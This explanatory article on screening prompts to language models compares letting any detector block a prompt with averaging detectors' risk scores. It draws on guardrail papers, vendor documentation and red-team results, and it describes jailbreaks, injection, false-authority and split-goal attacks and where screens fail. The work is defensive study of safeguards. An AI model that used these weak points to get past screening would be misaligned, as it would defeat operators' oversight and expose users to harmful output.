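# Screening prompts to language models: letting any layer block versus averaging risk scores

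## What prompt screening does and two ways to reach a decision

Prompt screening means checking the text sent to a large language model before the model responds. The operator of a chatbot or an AI agent places one or more automatic detectors between the user and the model. If their results suggest an attack, the system blocks the prompt and returns a stock refusal. These detectors are a type of guardrail, a safeguard that monitors a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe input screening as the first line of defence and note that it saves computing resources, since a blocked prompt never reaches the main model.

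Operators screen for harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, which overlap. In a harmful request, the user openly asks for something the operator does not want to provide, such as working malware. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection is input that overrides the instructions an application's designer gave the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates direct injection, which comes from the user, from indirect injection, which an attacker plants in a web page or document that the application later feeds to the model. NIST attributes many of these weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web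 form runs as a database command.

In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP says fewer clean exploits reach a public database because teams fight injection hard. Its main advice is to assume that the boundary around the model's instructions will eventually fail, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. Screening is therefore one of several safeguards and shouldn't be expected to stop every attack.

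No single detector is thorough and also uses little compute, so operators often use several and combine their results into one decision. They can either let any detector block the prompt or average the detectors' scores and compare the average with a single cut-off.

### Layers and their scores

A layer is one detector in the screening system. Most layers produce a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 for how dangerous a prompt looks, but they calculate it in very different ways.

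Pattern rules, the simplest kind of layer, compare the prompt with a list of suspicious phrases or text templates. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, includes a matcher of this kind that runs before the model reads anything. The paper describes the matcher as lightweight, with much room for improvement. Pattern rules are fast and easy to inspect, but Wang and colleagues note that they falter on attacks that match no known pattern. They normally report only a match or no match, so an operator who wants a graded score has to add one, for example by giving each pattern a severity.

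A similarity layer measures how close a prompt is in meaning to stored examples. It first converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then measures the distance to the examples. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a defence for systems built from several language models, scores a text by its highest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) to any entry on a fixed list of phrases. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the prompt with its nearest neighbours in a store of both safe and harmful prompts.

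A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and estimates how likely a prompt is to be an attack. The one in *Sentra-Guard* learned from more than 56,000 samples. The layer that takes the most compute is usually a second language model acting as judge. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes a judge instructed to identify the user's intent, look for signs of legitimate purpose and review its own reasoning before giving a verdict. The judge also reads the whole conversation, which helps when no single message looks dangerous.

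Rebuff, an early open-source prototype for detecting prompt injection, already stacked such layers, combining heuristic rules, a database of past attacks and a language-model detector. It also used canary tokens, which are marker words hidden in the prompt that reveal a leak if they appear in the output.

### Thresholds, errors and calibration

A filter turns a risk score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a filter on a model's output passes text if its risk score is at or below the threshold and removes it otherwise. The same rule applies to prompts, though the treatment of a score exactly equal to the threshold may differ.

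Two rates describe how well a threshold works. Suppose a gateway receives 1,000 harmless prompts and 50 attacks, and blocks 20 of the harmless prompts and 40 of the attacks. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it blocks, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Its recall, the share of attacks it blocks, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The share of blocked prompts that are harmless also depends on how common attacks are. Here it is 20 out of 60. If only 5 attacks had arrived and the two rates were the same, it would have been 20 out of 24.

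Lowering a threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate, and it never reduces either. A detector that tends to score attacks above harmless prompts can therefore still be unusable, because it may not make acceptable decisions once the operator has capped the number of false blocks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats the scoring and the decisions as separate questions.

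Designers often choose a tolerable rate of false blocks and set the threshold to match. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) sets its classifier's threshold so that at most 3% of benign inputs exceed it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an account of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned one of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot exchanges. That rate is measured over all conversations, not just harmless ones, so it is close to a false-positive rate only where attacks are rare. Over a million harmless prompts, 3% means 30,000 wrongful refusals and 0.1% means 1,000.

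A risk score is a probability only if the layer has good calibration. Among 100 prompts that a calibrated layer scores at about 0.9, roughly 90 should turn out to be attacks. A cosine similarity of 0.9 carries no such meaning. (Some authors, Cunningham and colleagues among them, also use "calibrate" for tuning a threshold to a target rate, which does not turn scores into probabilities.)

Calibration also depends on the prompts designers used to establish it. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied a standard correction to a family of simple word-frequency classifiers so that their scores would match observed frequencies. One of these classifiers caught 95.5% of attacks when the training and test prompts came from the same mix of sources, but only 27.0% when the test attacks came from sources outside the training data. The second test set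 was made up almost entirely of attacks, and the classifier scored most of them too low to flag, so its scores there cannot have been accurate probabilities. In addition, 55% of the prompts in the full collection were malicious, and a probability fitted to that mix will run too high in ordinary traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

### The two rules

Let sᵢ be the risk score from layer i. Under the any-layer rule, each layer also has its own threshold tᵢ, and the system applies this test:

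block if sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one layer i

Each layer therefore has a veto, meaning it can block a prompt on its own. If all the layers use the same threshold, the rule is equivalent to comparing the highest score with that threshold. The order of the layers doesn't affect the verdict. The rule also allows early exit, which means the system can stop checking once one layer's score reaches its threshold, because no later score can reverse the block.

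Under the weighted-average rule, each layer has a weight wᵢ, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and there is one shared threshold τ:

block if w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ τ

Under averaging, no layer has its own threshold. The decision depends on the combined score, so one high score can have the same effect as several moderate ones. Averaging also assumes that the scores are on comparable scales, which may not hold when one is a similarity and another an estimated probability. The any-layer rule can avoid this problem because the operator can set each layer's threshold separately.

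*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) uses four gates, all run by a separate language model. Before the protected model responds, three gates check what the request would accomplish, whether the user claims an authority nobody has verified, and whether the conversation is escalating towards something harmful. The fourth checks the draft answer. The system blocks as soon as any gate returns its danger verdict. The gates give labels instead of scores, so there are no numeric thresholds to set. Guida and colleagues present this design as a way to avoid dilution, which happens when a system averages one layer's strong alarm with low scores from the others and the alarm is lost.

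Hasan and colleagues compute a weighted sum of three scores, from a trained classifier, a similarity search and a general-purpose language model that tests whether the prompt fits the description "harmful". Dividing the weights and the threshold by the total of the weights turns any such sum into a weighted average without changing any verdict. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a detector that averages two scores, one based on the prompt and one on the model's forthcoming response, with weights λ and 1 − λ. To set λ and the threshold, the procedure tries 99 values of λ, from 0.01 to 0.99, each with many thresholds. It picks a compromise between missed attacks and false blocks on validation data, so the quality of the settings depends on the quality of the labelled examples.

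The same choice arises in work on whole conversations. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which looks for the point where a dialogue becomes a jailbreak, first adds two scores with equal weight, then considers using each score to choose a separate stopping point and combining those points instead.

### Three designs that share a name

Engineers often call a sequence of detectors a cascade. The name has a long history in machine learning, for which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites Viola and Jones's 2001 object detector. That detector searched images for faces by running a series of tests on each patch and discarding the patch at the first failure, so most of the computation went to the few patches likely to contain a face.

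Prompt screening now covers at least three kinds of decision. The Cognitive Firewall uses the any-layer design, in which any single layer can block a prompt.

In a confirming cascade, an alarm from a light layer sends the prompt to a stronger layer instead of blocking it. Cunningham and colleagues built one that examines the user's input together with the model's reply as it appears. A light classifier checked all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier, which decided whether to refuse. Because a first-stage flag doesn't cause a refusal by itself, the designers could let the light classifier flag freely. A block requires alarms from both stages, whereas one alarm is enough under the any-layer rule.

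Other systems let a layer block the prompt, allow it or pass it on. Kramár and colleagues start with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal numbers the protected model computes while it processes a prompt. The system allows the prompt if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is at or above an upper threshold, and otherwise lets a language model decide. Majhi and colleagues use the same logic in three stages: pattern rules, a word-frequency classifier and a small neural network. By default, a stage blocks above 0.65, allows below 0.35 and passes everything else on. In both systems, a low score from an early stage ends the checks and lets the prompt through, whereas an any-layer sequence would continue to the next layer.

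*Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's benchmark paper, uses the term even more loosely, applying "cascade ensemble" to a system that pools its signals under one global threshold. That system is closer to the weighted-average rule than to anything described above. From here on, "cascade" without a qualifier means a sequence in which any layer can block.

### A four-layer gateway

The two rules are easier to compare on a hypothetical gateway with four layers: pattern rules, similarity to known attacks, a trained classifier and a language-model judge. Under the any-layer rule, each layer has a threshold of 0.9. Under the weighted-average rule, each layer has a weight of 0.25, and the shared threshold is 0.5. A real operator would choose these settings from data.

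Three prompts pass through the gateway. Prompt A triggers only the classifier. Prompt B gets a middling score from every layer. Prompt C is a harmless security question, such as a student asking how password managers store their data, but its vocabulary raises all four scores slightly above zero. The gateway has only the scores to judge A and B by, and they are not enough to determine whether either prompt is an attack.

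| | A: lone alarm | B: weak agreement | C: harmless security question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Similarity to known attacks | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Trained classifier | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Language-model judge | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average score | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Any-layer rule (0.9) | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Weighted-average rule (0.5) | Allow | Block | Allow |

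Both rules let the student's question through. The any-layer rule blocks only A, and the average blocks only B.

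## The case for letting any layer block

The any-layer rule blocks prompt A because the trained classifier flagged it, even though every other layer scored it near 0. The main argument for doing so is that layers specialise in detecting different kinds of attack. The pattern rules gave A a low score because it matched none of their patterns, but any attack phrased in new words would also match none, so their low score is weak evidence that the classifier is wrong.

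In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) make this argument for chatbots that retrieve documents before answering. Their first layer reads the user's message, the second removes or marks suspicious documents, and the third checks the model's answer. They call the layers "not redundant" because each covers a different stage of an attack. A check of the user's message can't find an instruction hidden in a retrieved document, so a clean result from the first layer isn't evidence that the documents are safe. The full system cut the share of successful attacks from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Those figures cover all three layers, and only the first screens prompts.

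Some layers enforce rules unrelated to what the other layers look for. In Databricks' *Tutorial* for its AI gateway, a custom policy rejects any request that mentions a confidential project by its codename. A question about the project may be otherwise harmless, so detectors for jailbreaks and harmful content should score it near 0. If the codename policy were one of four equally weighted layers, it could add at most 0.25 to the average, so the request would stay below a blocking threshold of 0.5 and reach the model.

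A layer may also return a verdict before it has anything to check. The Cognitive Firewall's consistency gate looks for escalation over a conversation, so on the first message it returns its safe verdict without running its language model. If a system converted that verdict to a score of 0 and averaged it with the other layers' scores, a check that never ran would lower the combined score. Designers could leave the gate out of the average on first messages and rescale the other weights, but they would have to anticipate every such case.

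### Separate settings and named reasons

Supporters of the any-layer rule also point out that it needs no weights, but the operator still has to choose as many numbers as with the weighted average. With four layers, the any-layer rule has four thresholds. The weighted average has one threshold and three free weights, since its four weights must sum to 1.

When any layer can block a prompt, the operator can choose each layer's threshold separately. If a better classifier becomes available, the operator sets its threshold and leaves the other three layers unchanged. Under averaging, a new classifier with differently spread scores changes the combined score for every prompt, so the weights and the shared threshold may all need adjusting. An operator who lets any layer block still has to watch the total number of false blocks, since each layer can add its own.

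Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* recommends a separate guardrail for each policy so that customers can tune, audit or disable each one independently. Each guardrail is a language model with instructions for checking a single policy. Customers can first run a new guardrail in a log-only mode, which records its verdicts on real traffic without enforcing them. If any layer can block, the extra prompts the new guardrail would block are exactly those that only it flags, so customers can identify them before turning on enforcement.

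When a guardrail blocks a request, the error message names the guardrail, so an operator who receives a complaint about a wrongful refusal knows which instructions to examine. Ahmed and colleagues log the layer and the detection mechanism for the same purpose. An averaging system can log each layer's score too, but all four layers contributed equally to prompt B's average of 0.60, so the scores don't show which one to fix.

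The evaluating model in the Databricks guardrails reports its confidence from 0 to 1, but the gateway blocks on any flag, whatever the confidence. It also blocks if a guardrail times out or returns an answer the gateway can't read. If every layer has a veto of this kind, a malfunction in any one of them can block a prompt.

### Ordered guards in gateway products

The Databricks guardrails run in parallel, but other products run their checks in sequence. In agentgateway's *Multi-layered guardrails*, the operator lists guards in a configuration file and the gateway applies them from top to bottom. The example begins with a pattern check that rejects requests containing social security numbers, credit card numbers or email addresses. OpenAI's moderation model comes next, followed by a checking service that the operator runs. The first two guards have their own refusal messages, so the user learns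 whether the problem was personal data or the moderation policy. The example sets no weights or shared threshold.

In agentgateway, a request must pass every guard before it reaches the model, according to *About guardrails*. The documentation recommends running the fast checks first, and lists a pattern check at under 1 millisecond and external moderation at 50 to 200 milliseconds. A guard can also mask text, such as a card number, with a placeholder and let the rest of the request continue.

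Databricks also offers a ranked version, in which a denial at one rank stops the evaluation of all later ranks. The tutorial places a built-in check for unsafe content at rank 1 and the codename policy at rank 10. Each custom policy returns a written reason when it denies a request.

A layer can combine weighted scores for related risks and still have the power to block. In Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence*, the input checks run in a fixed order, starting with a keyword and pattern filter and ending with a language-model judge. According to Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, the judge scores each message on safety from prompt injection, safety from jailbreaks, and relevance to the topic, with default weights of 40, 35 and 25. It blocks a message if the overall score falls below a pass threshold.

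### The Cognitive Firewall experiment

The Cognitive Firewall adds some experimental evidence to these arguments about convenience and logic. Guida and colleagues run all four gates on one small language model, Qwen3 8B, with separate instructions for each gate. Every verdict comes with a one-sentence reason.

The intent gate determines what a complete answer would provide, then returns "unsafe" only if that content would itself be harmful, such as working malware. A question about killing a software process should therefore pass. The context gate checks for claims of identity or permission, whatever the prompt's subject. It returns "manipulative" for someone posing as the system's developer, but "plausible" for a nurse who mentions the job to explain a question about a dose. The consistency gate checks the whole transcript and returns "escalating" for a harmful goal pursued in pieces or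 a gradual drift. The output gate withholds a draft answer that contains usable dangerous content.

Guida and colleagues used four attack sets. One had 100 direct harmful requests. The other three had 50 conversations each: gradual escalations, harmful goals split into innocent-looking questions, and jailbreaks written by people. They also used 120 prompts from the XSTest collection that sound dangerous but are harmless. A larger language model judged whether any answer delivered to the user was harmful.

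The comparison included two defences that read the whole conversation but reduce it to a single score. One follows *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and adds up risk across turns, giving older turns less weight. The other follows Temporal Context Awareness (TCA) and rescores the whole conversation at each turn. The first four rows below give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts refused.

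| | No defence | THRD-style | TCA-style | Cognitive Firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 45% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Gradual escalation | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Split-up goals | 30% | 20% | 24% | 2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 74% | 40% | 50% | 14% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 0% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

On direct requests, both single-score defences did as well as the firewall, and the THRD-style one also matched it on escalation. The firewall did better on the split-up goals and the human-written jailbreaks, by margins too large to put down to chance. Guida and colleagues also tested three published guard models that judge each message separately. Granite Guardian was the strongest of these on the human-written jailbreaks. It let 26% of them succeed, and the difference from the firewall could be due to chance, but it refused 21% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard refused only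 3% of the harmless prompts, fewer than the firewall, but let more than a third of the attacks succeed in each of the two hardest sets.

The record of which gate fired first gives some support to the idea that the gates specialise. It includes a further 16 prompts that relied on a false claim of authority.

| | Blocked | Intent | Context | Consistency | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 92 of 100 | 89 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
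| Gradual escalation | 50 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 2 |
| Split-up goals | 39 of 50 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 21 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 43 of 50 | 2 | 2 | 27 | 12 |
| False authority | 12 of 16 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The false-authority prompts are the clearest case for letting any layer block. The context gate accounted for all 12 blocks, and when Guida and colleagues removed it, the firewall blocked none. The gate hardly mattered on the other attack sets, so its failure to block prompts there did not indicate that they were safe.

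The gates overlapped more on direct requests. The intent gate fired first in 89 of the 92 blocks, but removing it lowered the total only to 86, because other gates caught most of the same attacks. The gate named in a block is therefore only the first one that fired, and others might have caught the same attack. Some blocks also did not prevent any harm. Without the consistency gate, the firewall blocked 36 of the 50 escalations instead of all 50, but none of the attacks succeeded.

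### Whether the blocking rule produced the result

Guida and colleagues never tested a different rule for combining the verdicts of all four gates. For their removal tests, they ran each conversation once with blocking turned off and recorded every verdict. They could have used the same records, without rerunning the conversations, to see what happens if a block requires two danger verdicts instead of one, but they used them only to test removing gates. They describe the essential commitment of their design as keeping the gates categorical and independently defensible, "not the aggregation rule".

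Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found that 16 of 19 layered defences were evaluated by removing or isolating their components. They also showed that this method can mislead. In their own gateway, one stage received only borderline prompts from earlier stages. Switching it off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what the system did with the prompts that stage would have judged. The any-layer rule avoids this ambiguity because removing a gate has the same effect as making it always return "safe". The removal tests on the Cognitive Firewall therefore fairly measure what each gate adds to the others, but they don't measure what the rule adds.

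The single-score defences are also a weak stand-in for averaging. Guida and colleagues wrote both themselves from published descriptions, set the constants by hand, and left out the part of THRD that evaluates the model's responses. They treat the comparison as a lower bound on what those designs can do. In the original, Ma and colleagues rate the current message's risk R from 1 to 5 and calculate:

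F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

Here H combines warnings from the conversation's history and the model's previous response. H is never negative, so a calm history can't lower the score of a dangerous current message. The system refuses when the score exceeds 3.5, so a message rated 4 or 5 causes a refusal whatever came before. The current message's rating is in effect a veto, and the objection that averaging dilutes a strong alarm doesn't apply to it.

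Ma and colleagues ran something close to the missing test. They kept their modules fixed and combined H's two warnings in different ways, using a weighted sum, the larger of the two, and a geometric mean, which is zero unless both warnings are present. Attack success stayed below 2% with every formula. In a separate test, removing any one of the three assessment modules raised attack success from 1.6% to between 17% and 26%. This suggests that the choice of checks matters more than how a system combines them. But the formula test used an easier attack method that simpler defences also handled well, and the current message's rating kept its full influence under every formula.

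Guida and colleagues cite Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) for the claim that averaging is inadequate. Corll considers an average taken over the turns of a conversation. Four messages that each score 0.5 average 0.5, and sending more of them doesn't raise the average, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. A rule that blocks when any single message reaches that threshold would miss the attack too. Corll instead proposes a single score that starts from the highest message score and increases when suspicious messages recur. It caught 90.8% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.20%. An operator can therefore accept the objection to averaging without adopting the any-layer rule.

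The output gate also complicates the comparison, because it doesn't screen prompts. It fired first in 21 of the 39 blocks on split-up goals. When Guida and colleagues removed it, attack success rose from 2% to 16% on that set and from 14% to 32% on the human-written one. The THRD-style defence, also without its response check, let through 20% and 40% respectively. As a pure input screen, the firewall therefore stopped only two more conversations out of 50 on the first set and four more on the second, too few to rule out chance. Without the output gate, it still refused far fewer harmless prompts than the THRD-style defence (2% against 22%).

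The gates had some advantage over the baselines because Guida and colleagues developed the gates' instructions on the first conversations of each set but didn't tune the baselines to each set. Attack success was similar on held-out conversations, at 0% for escalation, 4% for split-up goals and 14% for human-written jailbreaks. All four gates share one underlying model, so a single successful injection could flip every verdict at once.

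The 8% refusal rate excludes one likely source of false blocks, the consistency gate, because every XSTest prompt is a single message and the gate always passes the first message. The gate fired first in 89 of the 132 blocks on the three sets of conversations, but Guida and colleagues didn't measure how often it would interrupt a long, harmless conversation.

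## The case for one combined score

Prompt B scores 0.60 on all four layers of the example gateway, and only the weighted average blocks it. Supporters of averaging think this is the right result because four detectors that work in different ways all gave the prompt a raised score, and a rule that blocks only when a single layer's score is high ignores that agreement.

The value of that agreement depends on each score's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an attack is to get that score than a harmless prompt. Suppose 1 in 100 prompts is an attack and, on every layer, an attack is three times as likely as a harmless prompt to score 0.60. One such score raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 3%, which few operators would consider enough to block the prompt. If the layers make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply, so four scores of 0.60 have a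 combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 and raise the probability to 45%. If all four layers are reacting to the same alarming word, the last three scores add no information and the probability stays at about 3%.

### Averaging out stray alarms

Averaging also protects users from one detector's mistake. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a detector for conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it once they removed the word "emergency". If one layer of the gateway made a similar mistake and scored a harmless prompt at 0.95 while the others scored it at 0.10, the any-layer rule would block the prompt. The average would be 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5.

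The statistical argument treats each layer's score as the prompt's correct score plus a random error. If the errors of k layers are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides the variance by k², so the average has variance σ²/k. With four layers, the typical error of the average is half that of a single layer.

Averaging can greatly reduce false blocks. Suppose harmless prompts deserve a score of 0.3, each layer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the blocking threshold is 0.7. A single layer would block about 2.3% of these prompts, while the average of four independent layers would block about 3 in 100,000. Averaging also makes attack scores more consistent, since one layer's accidental low score has less effect.

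Real detectors often make the same mistakes, because they learn from similar data and react to similar words. If every pair of layers has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four-layer average in the example would block about 0.6% of the harmless prompts. That is a quarter of the single layer's rate, but about 180 times the rate with independent errors. Adding more layers cannot bring the average's variance below ρσ², so a second detector of a different kind can help more than several similar ones.

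The calculation assumes that all the layers are trying to measure the same thing. With specialised layers, averaging can cause dilution instead.

### One place to set the false-positive budget

An operator who averages has one threshold to set. With 10,000 prompts known to be harmless and a limit of 1% false blocks, the operator sorts the combined scores and puts the threshold at the 100th highest. Under the any-layer rule, many different sets of four thresholds would give the same overall rate, so the operator has to decide how many false blocks to allow each layer. The layers' false blocks also overlap, so adding their separate rates would overstate the overall rate.

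A combined score needs the right threshold. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) average the probabilities from three small neural networks and block at 0.65. They chose networks with different faults. One rarely flags harmless prompts. Another caught every jailbreak in their first test but is too sensitive. The third sorts prompts into 15 classes poorly, but its estimate that a prompt is not harmless still contributes to the average.

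On a test set of 50 prompts, the average had an F1 score of 0.92, against 0.87 for the best single network. (F1 combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks.) Neves and colleagues got the 0.92 by trying many thresholds on those same 50 prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the average scored only 0.77. Two or three prompts could also account for the gain of 0.05 over the best single network.

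They also tested the system on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public collection of harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones. Here they measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUROC was 0.747 for the average and 0.650 for the conservative network alone, which is better evidence that averaging improved the ranking of prompts. But the threshold with the best F1 rose to 0.80, and the system still flagged 53% of the harmless prompts at that threshold. It would have flagged at least as many at the original threshold of 0.65.

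Errors in the individual models also carry over into the average. In the 50-prompt test, an earlier version of GuardNet without the conservative network flagged 33% of the harmless prompts, compared with 10% for the final version.

### Sentra-Guard

Hasan and colleagues' *Sentra-Guard* uses a combined score. It translates each prompt into English and runs three detectors in parallel: a trained classifier, a similarity search and a general-purpose language model. It blocks the prompt if the weighted sum of their scores reaches the threshold.

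When a prompt scores below the threshold, a human reviewer still decides whether to let it through if the score is close to the threshold or the detectors disagree. Prompt A, which only one detector flagged, is a clear case of disagreement, so a reviewer could catch an attack that the average had missed. This review takes time and labour. Hasan and colleagues report an average of 47 milliseconds per prompt, which can hardly include a person reading anything.

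Reviewers also help the system learn. When a reviewer confirms an attack, the system adds the prompt's embedding to its store of harmful examples. This takes less than two minutes, compared with two to four hours for retraining the classifier. Hasan and colleagues report that adding 500 confirmed attacks improved recall by 4.2% and reduced false positives by 11%.

In the reported results, Sentra-Guard missed 1 of 24,145 attacks in a collection called HarmBench-28K and wrongly flagged seven harmless prompts, which contained technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter". Its accuracy was 99.98%. The best of three comparison systems combined simple rules with several classifiers and reached 92.83%. On three other collections, Sentra-Guard's accuracy was between 98.9% and just under 100%.

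These results are weak evidence for the weighted sum itself. Hasan and colleagues don't give the weights or test another rule on the same three scores. They state that no single component matches the combination, but they report separate results only for the general-purpose model, which had an accuracy of 88.76%. The trained classifier learned from the same collection that supplied the main test, so it may have done nearly as well alone. If its weight was large, the weighted sum would have been little more than the classifier's score.

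Another problem is that many of the test prompts may have been used in training. Hasan and colleagues describe setting aside 15% of a collection of about 28,000 prompts for testing. That would be roughly 4,200 prompts, far fewer than the 24,145 attacks in their results. They acknowledge that they tuned the threshold on this collection and that it may not suit other traffic.

### A probe and a classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++

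*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides much stronger evidence, because Cunningham and colleagues tested the same detectors separately and together. Their defences are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework.

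One of the two detectors is a linear probe. As the protected model processes each token (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The total is a logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, while 0.9 has a logit of 2.2 and 0.999 a logit of 6.9. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model.

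The probe also relies on averaging. A single token can produce a spuriously high logit, so during training the designers averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens. This worked better than no averaging, but much longer windows made the probe worse.

The other detector is an exchange classifier, a separate language model that reads the user's input together with the protected model's reply. Cunningham and colleagues had two versions, a small one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third as large.

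They compared the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tried to get harmful information. The training data included no exchanges from these red-teamers. Each detector and combination had a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so none could catch more attacks just by refusing more often. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, beating the extra-small classifier and almost matching the small one.

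To combine two detectors, Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of their logits:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the small and extra-small classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair needs more computation.

For each pair, Cunningham and colleagues chose the α that allowed the fewest successful attacks on the test set, so every combination looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This overestimate is probably small for the probe paired with the small classifier, because equal weights did almost as well as the best α.

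The gain is probably larger because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the attack attempts. The probe and the small classifier agreed less than the two external classifiers did, although all had learned from the same kind of data. This matches the formula for correlated errors, in which averaging helps more when the correlation is lower. The measurement covers only attacks, so it is not direct evidence about whether the detectors' false alarms are independent too. The probe did, however, flag harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

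### The production system

The final system uses the average only for suspicious exchanges. The probe monitors everything, and when its score exceeds a threshold, the small classifier examines the exchange as well. The system then calculates

z = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

and refuses if the result is high enough. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment that recorded decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 would reach the classifier and 50 would end in a refusal. Escalation also accounts for much of the saving in computation.

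The paper compares this system with three others. The first, from the previous generation, has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The second replaces them with one exchange classifier, and the third is the two-stage confirming cascade described earlier. Red-teamers tried to make each system answer eight forbidden questions. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

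| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

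Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak, meaning one that could get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. They had found four universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system and one for the exchange classifier. The bounty programme produced none for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found some.

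The production system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but the counts are too small to attribute that to averaging. At the two-stage cascade's rate, red-teamers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could easily be chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The test on 7,000 fixed exchanges is better evidence for averaging because it kept the attacks and the refusal rate the same.

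The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as covering harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But the paper counts refusals across all traffic, and its version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade, neither of which averages scores, refused slightly less than the production system, although the measurements come from different periods.

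All these results also come from detectors that can read the model's reply. A system that screens only prompts has less information, and its layers may not complement each other in the same way.

### Why averaging works for this pair

The probe and the classifier are both strong detectors trained to recognise the same harm, so a low score from one is evidence that an alarm from the other is false. A low score from a codename filter does not help determine whether a prompt is a jailbreak.

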